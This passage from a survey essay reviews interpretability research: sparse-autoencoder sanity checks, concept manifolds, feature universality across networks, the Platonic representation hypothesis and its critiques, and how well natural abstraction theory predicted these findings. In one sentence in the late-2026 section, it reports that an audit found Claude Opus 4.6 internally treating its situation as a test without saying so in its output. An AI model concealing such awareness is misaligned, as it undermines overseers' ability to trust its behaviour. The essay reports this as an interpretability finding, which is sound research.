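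Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. In one baseline, every direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. They trained autoencoders on 500 million tokens, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, and compared them on four standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
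|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look, because directions in the "partly random" baseline can still change substantially during training. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the baseline has plenty of room to learn.

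Korznikov and colleagues also kept the random directions completely fixed. The variance explained then fell to 0.58, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The detection score was 0.70 for both the random and the trained dictionary at one sparsity setting. Learning the directions therefore seems to help with rebuilding activations and editing facts. The detection test provides almost no evidence for the learned directions, because a few of the 73,728 entries will match almost any concept by chance.

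In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the top-k type recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The test may be harsher than real conditions in one way, since 20 features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than 160 active entries in 2,304. But it shows that a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them.

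Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not passing judgment on the method. They also noticed that the loss levels off early in training, while the directions are still close to where they started. This may partly explain why different seeds give different dictionaries, although they don't claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

### Curved concepts in pieces

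Concepts such as temperature or the time of year often lie along curves, which a dictionary of single directions has to approximate. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how it does so. (A manifold here is a smooth, low-dimensional shape such as a circle or a curved sheet.)

A dictionary can capture a circle with a small, fixed group of entries that span its plane, so that their strengths act as coordinates, or it can tile the circle, with each entry covering one arc. The sparsity penalty favours tiling for the same reason that it favours absorption. For a point halfway between two perpendicular axes on a circle of radius 1, the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with two coordinates, but only 1 with a single entry pointing straight at it. Bhalla and colleagues also describe a messier outcome, dilution, in which many overlapping entries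 each capture part of the shape and no small group accounts for all of it.

They first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active entries. With fewer, they split the shapes into pieces, and with more, they diluted them.

Then they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens and several sizes and sparsity levels. They kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added entries one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could rebuild. Rebuilding the shape took far more entries than it has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For historical years, most autoencoders had some entries that were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Nobody looking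 at a single entry would suspect that the network represents years along a continuous curve.

Bhalla and colleagues present this partly as a defence of sparse dictionaries. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so training with different seeds should give different entries. Steering with one entry pushes the activations off the curve, which would explain why such steering often works badly. On this view, the dictionary contains the information, but researchers have been wrong to read it one entry at a time.

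To recover whole shapes, they looked for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other entries. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call the approach a workaround, because many entries respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

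Fragments can be appropriate, however. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model represents weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. If so, one entry per day is a fair description of weekdays, even if similar fragments misrepresent temperature.

### What the method builds in

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of sparse directions whatever activations it receives, so getting such a list is not evidence that the network, or the world, consists of sparse linear concepts. Poor reconstruction of the activations could in principle count against those assumptions, but even dictionaries with fixed random directions explain more than half of the variance. Recognisable labels are also weak evidence, because entries from random networks can have them.

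Other findings, such as steering, are harder to explain as products of the method. The training loss contains nothing about the model's output, so if pushing along an entry makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, the network must respond to that direction in a way that matches the label. Some caution is needed with the fact-editing scores, because that test trains a filter to select which entries to change, and even random directions do moderately well when there are enough to choose from. Testing a single entry chosen in advance is stricter, and not every entry passes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that an entry's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

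The objection also doesn't apply to comparisons with random networks when the trained network does better, as it did on the spread of entries over different words and in chess. Nor does it apply to the bridge feature's response to photographs, because an autoencoder trained only on text can't have created the link between the word and the picture. Some linear features were found without sparse dictionaries, including the directions for piece ownership that probes found in OthelloGPT.

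These results make a reasonable case that networks have and use some human-like concepts. The millions of other entries in a dictionary are weaker evidence. It would be wrong to count 34 million entries as 34 million concepts, or to treat the share of entries with good descriptions as the share of a network's concepts that people would recognise.

The training loss also doesn't select for natural latents. It is computed on one set of activations at a time, so it doesn't depend on mediation or redundancy. A dictionary entry might be a natural latent, but its presence in the dictionary is no reason to expect that.

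### The field in late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to list everything in a network. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team followed in 2026. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for reasoning they don't write down and finding the causes of misbehaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). These changes in priorities don't refute sparse dictionaries, which Anthropic researchers were still developing in June 2026.

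One newer method drops both sparsity and linearity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The method helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. As evidence for natural abstraction, it has a similar weakness to the sparse autoencoder. Its descriptions are always in human language, so they can't show that the network's concepts were human-like to begin with.

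Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire argue for going back to individual neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is better evidence of sparsity than a dictionary can provide, because it doesn't depend on training a second network. Short descriptions of the neurons could also be used to distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy.

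Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that described a car feature spreading across dog neurons in InceptionV1, and now says that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. Cammarata roughly estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job when strongly active in a given direction, positive or negative, and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, the median neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. If the new estimate is right, much of the mixing of concepts within neurons that sparse dictionaries were meant to undo was never there. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job.

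## Why do different networks learn similar features?

A dictionary of features from one network can't show where those features came from. If separately trained networks have the same features, the most likely reason is something the networks have in common. That might be the world, as natural abstraction theory holds. It might also be the text or pictures they learned from, the people who produced that material, or the way engineers build and train networks. Most studies measure how similar networks are without separating these causes, and their definitions of "similar" vary.

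### Features that are active on the same words

The most direct way to match features between two networks is to run the same text through both and record how strongly each feature activates on every token. Two features that rise and fall together have a correlation close to 1, while unrelated features have a correlation close to 0.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare two small language models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, in which each position can draw directly on any earlier one. Mamba-130M instead carries a running summary forward from word to word. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 entries on every layer of both models. For each Pythia entry, they looked for the Mamba entry that correlated best with it over a million tokens.

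Mamba has 24 layers, so each search covered almost 590,000 candidates, and the best match will correlate a little by chance. Random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity almost always had an average correlation below 0.2. For comparison, the researchers also matched Pythia with a second Pythia model, and two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model with each other.

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
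|---|---|---|
| Pythia with itself | Dictionary seed | 0.806 |
| Pythia with a second Pythia | Dictionary and model seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia with Mamba | Dictionary, model and architecture | 0.681 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 appears even between dictionaries trained on the same network, because dictionaries depend on their random seed. Retraining the model lowers the average correlation by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.04. More than a quarter of Pythia's entries had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching entries also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so an entry in Pythia's third layer usually matched one around Mamba's sixth.

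Wang and colleagues also found that both models have induction circuits, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry". The details differ because Mamba often stores information about a word one position late.

Simple features tend to have higher correlations between models. Among the matched pairs inspected by hand, both models had an entry for the phrase "more or less", with a correlation of 0.83. The best match for a Pythia entry for the concept of being was an entry for "was" and the word before it, with a correlation of only about 0.3. The average correlation therefore depends heavily on features that track particular words, and even untrained networks yield entries of that kind. Two features can also correlate highly but differ in meaning, as with the detectors for fur and for dogs.

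In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two networks by correlation, then tested whether the paired features are arranged the same way in both. They used two scores. SVCCA measures how well combinations of directions in one network line up with combinations in the other. RSA, which is stricter, compares the distances between features. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero.

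These scores typically cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. The researchers dropped pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. The main comparisons were also between closely related models, such as two Gemma models or two Pythia models, because the method requires both networks to split text into the same tokens.

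Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several networks at once. Lan and colleagues mention universal sparse autoencoders, which do this for vision models. They also mention a separate study by Kondapaneni and colleagues, which found some visual concepts shared between models and others unique to one. A joint dictionary avoids the need to match features between networks, but it favours shared entries because one list has to describe every network. A defender of abstraction theory can explain unique features by saying that each network has learned a different part of the full set of natural abstractions. That explanation is reasonable within limits, but without any, no unique feature could count against the theory.

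### Pictures and captions with the same neighbours

The best-known claim of convergence is about networks' overall representations rather than individual features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Their main new evidence was that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, even though vision models receive pictures and language models receive text.

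To test this, researchers take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that the vision model places closest to it. They then list the ten captions that the language model places closest to that picture's caption, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. If three do, the score is 0.3. In a later replication with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the average score was 0.135, or 1.35 shared pairs out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared pairs by chance.

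Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect agreement between networks. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5%, and both together in 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5% of scenes, so they appear together 8 times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information. Contrastive learning, a common training method, gives related items similar vectors. In an idealised case, the dot product of two items' vectors approaches their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every scene produces one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information, the ratio is 8 in both the pictures and the captions. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same dot products, even if they had no training examples in common.

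*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out how much the argument depends on that one-to-one assumption. People leave things out of real captions selectively. For example, they might mention the leash in only a quarter of the pictures that show a dog with one, because they take it for granted, but always mention a leash without a dog. The ratio in the captions would then fall from 8 to 5, and the two models should no longer agree exactly.

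### How the Platonic hypothesis has fared

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. First, wider networks produce longer lists of activations. With only 1,024 items to compare, even unrelated long lists get a positive score on measures that use all the similarities between items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). Second, deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. The best score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, just as one roll of a die averages 3.5 but the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8.

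To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired the pictures with the wrong captions, found the best score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded nearly all of these. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

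Two later papers dispute parts of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the nearest-neighbour score differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these differences, the researchers took the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model and compared which items the links joined. Agreement on these links still rose with model ability after the correction. Both this agreement and the agreement on neighbours weakened as the researchers required the distances to match more closely. Models seem to differ mainly in the exact distances.

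In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the second measure mostly repeats the first. They also showed that the correction can reverse a trend by itself. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 and a large one 0.40, and chance is 0.10 for the layers that produced these scores. The large model is ahead. But if a different layer of the large model has a chance level of 0.25, the correction uses that level instead, and the rescaled scores are about 0.22 for the small model and 0.20 for the large one.

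In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues instead corrected the scores at a fixed middle or final layer, using the original study's preprocessing. They conclude that whether networks converge on exact distances is still an open question.

A more serious problem for the original claim is that the score between vision and language models falls as the collection grows. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may just be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models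 still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

The score stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always using the closest 1%. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer scale of the comparison. The two papers largely agree that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

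Longer captions increase the similarity between vision and language models only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, the similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of the similarity between two vision models on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures. It was only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances.

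Their check on newer models was also unfavourable. In a set of 55 language models, the recent ones' similarity to DINOv2 did not rise with their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The earlier trend predicted that similarity less accurately than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction.

Some of the variation between models comes from the captions. One scene can be described in many ways, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates what a model represents about the scene from what it represents about the wording. Correcting for sensitivity to wording changes which models rank highest and how scores vary with model size. So scores might rise with size because larger models are less sensitive to wording, even if they represent the scene no differently.

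*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the agreement could reflect spurious correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. Shuffling the captions controls for accidental matches, and the agreement on neighbours remains after that control. But even a reliable correlation may not reveal what a representation is about. The paper suggests the more modest reading that models converge on whatever statistical structure generates their observations.

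The loss of fine detail matters less for natural abstraction than for the Platonic hypothesis, because natural abstraction theory is about summaries.

 

If the two observables are a picture and its caption, the category "car" is redundant because either one reveals it, but the car's pose usually isn't, because few captions mention it. A natural latent over the two would therefore be coarse, which fits the coarse agreement these studies found. But shared human categories would produce the same result, so it doesn't favour the theory over its rivals.

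### Translating one network's vectors into another's

If two networks organise information in the same way, it should be possible to translate one network's vectors into the other's. This is an ordinary fitting problem when matched examples are available. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), the paper by Jha, Zhang and colleagues that a forum user raised with Wentworth, presents a method that needs no matched examples.

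The vec2vec method maps the vectors of two text models into a common space, and is trained to return each vector to where it started after a round trip between the models. This can work for the same reason that someone could line up two maps of the same towns with the names missing and one map rotated. There is only one way to line them up if the towns form an irregular pattern, but several rotations fit equally well if the towns form a perfect square. Translation without matched examples therefore works only if both networks arrange texts in a similar and fairly irregular pattern.

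In one test, the researchers translated vectors into those of a model called GTR, then searched 8,192 texts for the one whose real GTR vector was closest to each translation. The right text came first 99% of the time, and the average cosine similarity between translated and real vectors was 0.80. A baseline method reached 0.70 but almost never put the right text first, and on average ranked it about 2,774th, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence of a good translation.

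The training and test texts in this experiment came from the same collection, and both models were text models. Each vector summarises a whole text, so a successful translation doesn't show that the networks share any particular feature. A flexible translator can also recover information that no linear probe could read, as in the two-neuron example. Koepke and colleagues add that matching pictures with text in this way has worked only in restricted settings, such as small sets of labelled images.

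### Which shared cause?

If shared training data is the main cause, two networks with the same design should share far fewer features when they learn from separate datasets. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba can't test this, because both learned from the same text collection, the Pile. Other results give the idea some support. Six language models from different families ordered the pictures within each ImageNet class almost identically from their captions (0.94–0.98), while agreement between language and vision models was much lower. But the language and vision models also received different inputs during the test, which may explain some of that gap. Shared training data can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv2 learned from pictures and still agrees with text models on broad categories.

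Two training datasets with no item in common may still both come from people, which could explain why networks trained on them learn similar features. If so, networks should share human conventions as readily as they share categories from nature, and they should agree less when people had little influence on the data. Lan and colleagues unintentionally tested the first prediction when they measured how similarly two models arrange features for different groups of words. They compared each score with the score after shuffling the feature pairs.

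| Group | Pythia models | Shuffled | Gemma models | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Nature has the lowest score for Gemma and ties for the lowest for Pythia, while the calendar, which is largely a human convention, scores well in both. The ranking is rough because the groups differ in size and small groups score higher by chance. Calendar words also follow unusually regular patterns in text. Still, the table doesn't suggest that networks' features are most similar for the parts of the world that depend least on people.

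Testing the second prediction requires data from outside everyday human life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins on five datasets. The models differed in architecture, training task and form of input, yet their representations were significantly similar, and more so among models that performed better. This is some of the best evidence for a common world, because the behaviour of a molecule doesn't depend on what people find interesting. People still chose which molecules to include and which properties to predict, so a smaller human influence remains.

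A shared architecture or objective should matter most when the data stays the same. The small drop between the second Pythia and Mamba suggests that architecture has a modest effect, at least for two networks that both predict the next token. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found a clearer limit in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. It found evidence that different world models converge when they learn the same environment, but with constraints that depended on the architecture.

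Shi and colleagues studied two idealised learners that use different contrastive objectives on data with the same underlying structure. They proved that, with enough data, the learners agree on the order of all distances between items but not on the distances themselves. Under one training setting, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in the first learner correspond to about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 in the second, so every item keeps the same neighbours but the larger distances are compressed. This resembles what researchers see in real models, and it suggests that the structure of the data can determine which items are neighbours while the objective determines the exact distances. The resemblance may be partly luck, though, because some of the paper's experiments on ordinary trained networks contradicted its theoretical predictions.

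The common-world explanation makes the boldest prediction, that learners with different data, designs and objectives should still converge if they face the same world, and should stop converging if the world changes while everything else stays fixed. The scientific models and the world models are relevant to the first half of this prediction. None of the studies here tests the second half, the part that would distinguish the world's influence from the other causes.

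### Agreement with human concepts

Different networks could learn similar features without those features matching human concepts. Language models are poor evidence about whether they match, because these models learn from human writing.

Image networks are somewhat better evidence, because Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions these networks share also match brain scans. But Fort and colleagues' classifiers show that the match with human judgement can depend on a design choice.

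*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to test the Platonic hypothesis with brain data. If text, images and brain activity all reflect one underlying reality, and brains represent it in the ideal way, then anything that moves models towards that ideal should also make them more like brains. Greater size, greater ability and training on several kinds of data might do this. However, a positive result would be hard to interpret. When people in a scanner read the same sentences as the model, a better model of language could match their brain activity more closely for reasons that have little to do with the world beyond language.

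There is also some evidence from people. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two, learned ordinary concepts through touch. Her case shows that very different senses can lead to the same concepts, but having a human brain and a human teacher may also have helped her learn them.

The most useful cases are systems that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero. But probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts can't reveal concepts that people lack. The evidence from the scientific models is limited in a similar way, since agreement between models doesn't show that a chemist would recognise what they have in common.

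### Human-scale data or nature's own divisions?

Even if all the evidence of convergence is sound, networks may not have found divisions that exist in nature. Cameras are designed to suit human eyes, and people choose what to photograph and write about, so any network trained on this material will form categories like dogs and chairs, whether or not those categories reflect divisions in nature. A network trained only on simulated galaxies might not form either category.

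*Reality and Practice* makes a related argument based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts that networks are converging, but observes that the mathematics concerns only which things occur together in the data. On this view, pictures and words go together because human activity connects them, within physical limits, and the shared structure reflects practices at one point in time, which may later change.

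The sceptic's argument combines a point about scale with a point about choice, and there is a fairly strong reply to the point about scale. The energy of a gas is a useful summary for anyone who can measure the gas only roughly, but a poor one for a being that follows single molecules for a nanosecond. Whether energy is a useful summary therefore depends on the scale, but that doesn't make energy a human invention. Natural latents are already defined relative to a choice of observables, so the theory allows different abstractions at different scales.

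Even the description of a gas involves choices. Calculating its entropy in classical physics, for example, requires deciding how finely to divide the possible positions and velocities. The total energy and the number of molecules don't depend on that decision, so the reply still holds for them. But the reply narrows the claim, because "a wide variety of minds" now means minds that observe and act at roughly the same scale. That may be enough for understanding AI systems that work alongside people.

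The point about choice is harder to answer. A defender can say that people's interests are not arbitrary. We photograph dogs partly because a dog moves and behaves as a unit, so we may be choosing among divisions that already exist in nature. This is plausible for dogs, but much less so for countries and calendars, which are also concepts that networks share. Even if the world leads every capable mind to the concept of temperature, it wouldn't lead them all to the Fahrenheit scale. Networks trained on human text learn both, and we can't tell from a high similarity score which kind of concept they have in common.

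## Which of these findings did abstraction theory predict in advance?

Networks could resemble each other for several reasons, so the resemblance is stronger evidence for abstraction theory if the theory's supporters predicted it before anyone found it. Researchers had already found linear features, and features shared between networks, when Wentworth argued in August 2020 that networks learn natural abstractions, but many of the findings in language models came later.

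| Date | What researchers had observed | What abstraction theorists had said about networks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | In word vectors, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands closest to "queen" | – |
| November 2015 | Four image classifiers share some features but not others | – |
| November 2018 | Image generators contain units that add or remove trees | – |
| March 2020 | Several image classifiers have curve detectors, and researchers propose that features are universal | – |
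| August 2020 | – | Networks represent "tree" simply because it is a natural abstraction, and there is a 70% chance that they will do the same for human values |
| 2021 | – | The hypothesis has three parts, with an experiment for each |
| December 2022 | – | There is a 40% chance that alignment research will converge on decoding networks' internal language within one to two years |
| 2023–2024 | Sparse autoencoders extract many recognisable features from language models | By late 2024, Wentworth has largely given up hope of that convergence |
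| 2025 | Language models with different architectures share many features | There is "ample empirical evidence" that minds converge |

### What researchers knew by early 2020

The king and queen example was in print by January 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) takes it from earlier work, calls such results somewhat surprising, and develops models meant to preserve these linear regularities. This was more than seven years before Wentworth's argument.

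The standard test of this arithmetic has a flaw. If the vectors for countries all lie near one point and the vectors for cities near another, the step from any country to any city is about the same, even from France to London. Finding a similar step from each country to its capital therefore doesn't show that the model has represented capitals. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured this effect separately from the regular step between a country and its own capital. They concluded that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities.

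Evidence that networks share features is almost as old. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. All four were about equally accurate (58.65–58.84%). They then paired neurons from different copies by how closely their activity rose and fell together. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both copies and others in only one.

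Li and colleagues also found groups of neurons that covered the same low-dimensional space in different networks but divided it differently. One network might use six neurons to represent faces while another uses five. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds showed a similar pattern a decade later. The early evidence therefore supported partial convergence and counted against the idea that every network learns the same list of features.

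The tree units come from image generators. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared where in a picture a unit was active with where a particular object appeared. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes. The match was rough, since the unit's active area and the tables overlapped in only 34% of the area covered by either.

A unit can match an object without helping to produce it, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off and on. When they switched off a set of tree units, trees disappeared from pictures of churches and the buildings stayed. When they switched the same units on in other places, trees appeared there. Most of the units that matched objects were in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the later layers mainly matched materials, edges and colours. Bau and colleagues wrote that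 units matching varied examples of an object would suggest that generators use "similar abstractions as humans".

By March 2020, universality was an explicit hypothesis. Olah and colleagues presented it as speculative and acknowledged that earlier work on convergent learning had suggested it. Besides curve detectors, they had found units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps locate the edges of objects. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects.

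They also proposed a test of their own hypothesis. They said it would be "extremely strong evidence" if researchers could use artificial networks to predict a feature that nobody had yet found in a brain, and neuroscientists then found it there. Some neuroscientists had suggested the units for fine and coarse detail as a candidate.

### How "Alignment By Default" explained the tree units

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) considers whether AI built with ordinary methods might end up sharing human values. The argument starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The model contains all the information there is about trees, but picking out the trees would take a lot of further work. A model can therefore predict perfectly and still have no simple representation (in Wentworth's terms, "embedding") of trees.

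Yet many neural networks do have one. Wentworth says it may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of a picture), or a direction in the activations of a few neurons. Because this happens with a reasonable variety of designs and datasets, Wentworth infers that the cause can't be very special.

The proposed cause is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. A simulation of every molecule can keep details that have no effect far away, but a real network has limited capacity and does better to pass on a summary. Wentworth therefore expects many kinds of network to use natural abstractions.

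Limited room explains why a network would keep a summary of the tree, but not why it would store that summary in one neuron or along one direction. The theory doesn't cover how the summary is encoded.

The underlying idea of abstraction draws on physical systems such as gases and circuits, so discoveries about networks didn't inspire the whole theory. But Wentworth introduced one part of it, the claim that networks learn natural abstractions, to explain findings like the tree units. The essay also cites the "remarkable track record" of crude systems learning natural abstractions as a reason for confidence about human values. It is reasonable to use those findings as evidence, but citing them again as later confirmation counts them twice.

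Abstraction theory didn't predict linear features in advance either. In 2020, Wentworth mentioned that researchers had already found directions in neural networks that correspond to concepts, but he didn't predict that they would find more.

### The 70% forecast about human values

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth also gives "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values. The reasoning is that values are a property of humans in roughly the way that branching patterns are a property of trees, so if a good summary of "human" separates into parts, one of the parts should be values.

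This forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong, because it has no deadline and doesn't specify how simple the embedding must be. Wentworth also admits that researchers don't know what type of thing they are looking for, and might miss it even if it were "right under our noses". Researchers have since steered language models along directions for toxicity, truthfulness and refusal, which all relate to values, but a direction that makes a model refuse requests is not a representation of what people value.

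In a later forum comment, Wentworth described the forecast differently. He said the 70% had been for the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. These inputs are the things people care about, such as trees and other people. He raised the figure to at least 85%, and said he was less sure whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. The revised claim has more support, since networks represent many things people care about, but it is easier to satisfy than the one in the essay.

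If the original forecast came true, it would be only modest evidence for the theory. Wentworth wrote that even if natural abstraction were the wrong way to think about the subject, there would still be a reasonable chance of simple embeddings of human values, since networks already have simple embeddings of many other complicated things.

### The experiments proposed in 2021

Wentworth planned three experiments, one for each part of the hypothesis. He did not present them as forecasts, but the hypothesis implies a particular result for each. The tests of abstractability and human-compatibility both require a practical way to calculate which information survives over a distance. The direct method is to average over every possible state of whatever lies in between. Even 100 yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one. Wentworth hoped that better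 algorithms would eventually lead to an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard form. The attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life basically failed, so neither test has given a clear result.

The test of convergence was to look for known abstractions inside systems trained in a simulated world. Interpretability researchers have since run similar experiments for their own reasons, with OthelloGPT and the invented languages of Jiang and colleagues.

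These experiments show that networks can recover the structure of an artificial world, but nobody had calculated beforehand which concepts in those worlds were natural abstractions. Networks represented the concepts in the invented languages as directions even though those concepts were arbitrary, and the researchers who probed OthelloGPT initially looked for the wrong concept. So the third experiment has no clear result either, although researchers have come closer to running it.

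As a more practical test, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor meant to work by changing natural latents inside an image generator. If natural latents match human concepts, editing one should change something a person would recognise, such as the position of someone's head. The editor didn't work very well. Wentworth later said the results were about as good as those from the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, but that the standard was much higher this time. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, because they had deliberately taken the quickest shortcut at every step and this may have caused it. They thought they had learned little from the project.

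### The 40% forecast about alignment research

In December 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. In that scenario, interpretability researchers would run the experiments, and theorists would work out what kinds of mathematical structure to translate a network's internals into.

Interpretability grew quickly over those two years, and sparse autoencoders became its best-known tool. But the rest of alignment research didn't converge on interpretability, and the theoretical half of the programme didn't catch on. By late 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on common questions and methods, and considered its focus on language models a mistake. The largest interpretability teams later moved away from trying to decode whole networks. Some tools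 from 2026 translate activations into words, but they came after the deadline and don't use a theory of abstraction.

The forecast therefore didn't come true. This is weak evidence against Wentworth's judgement, because he gave it only a 40% chance. It is even weaker evidence about abstraction theory, since the forecast was about what researchers would choose to study. If everyone in the field had started decoding networks, the concepts they found could still have been unnatural.

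### Does it matter which came first?

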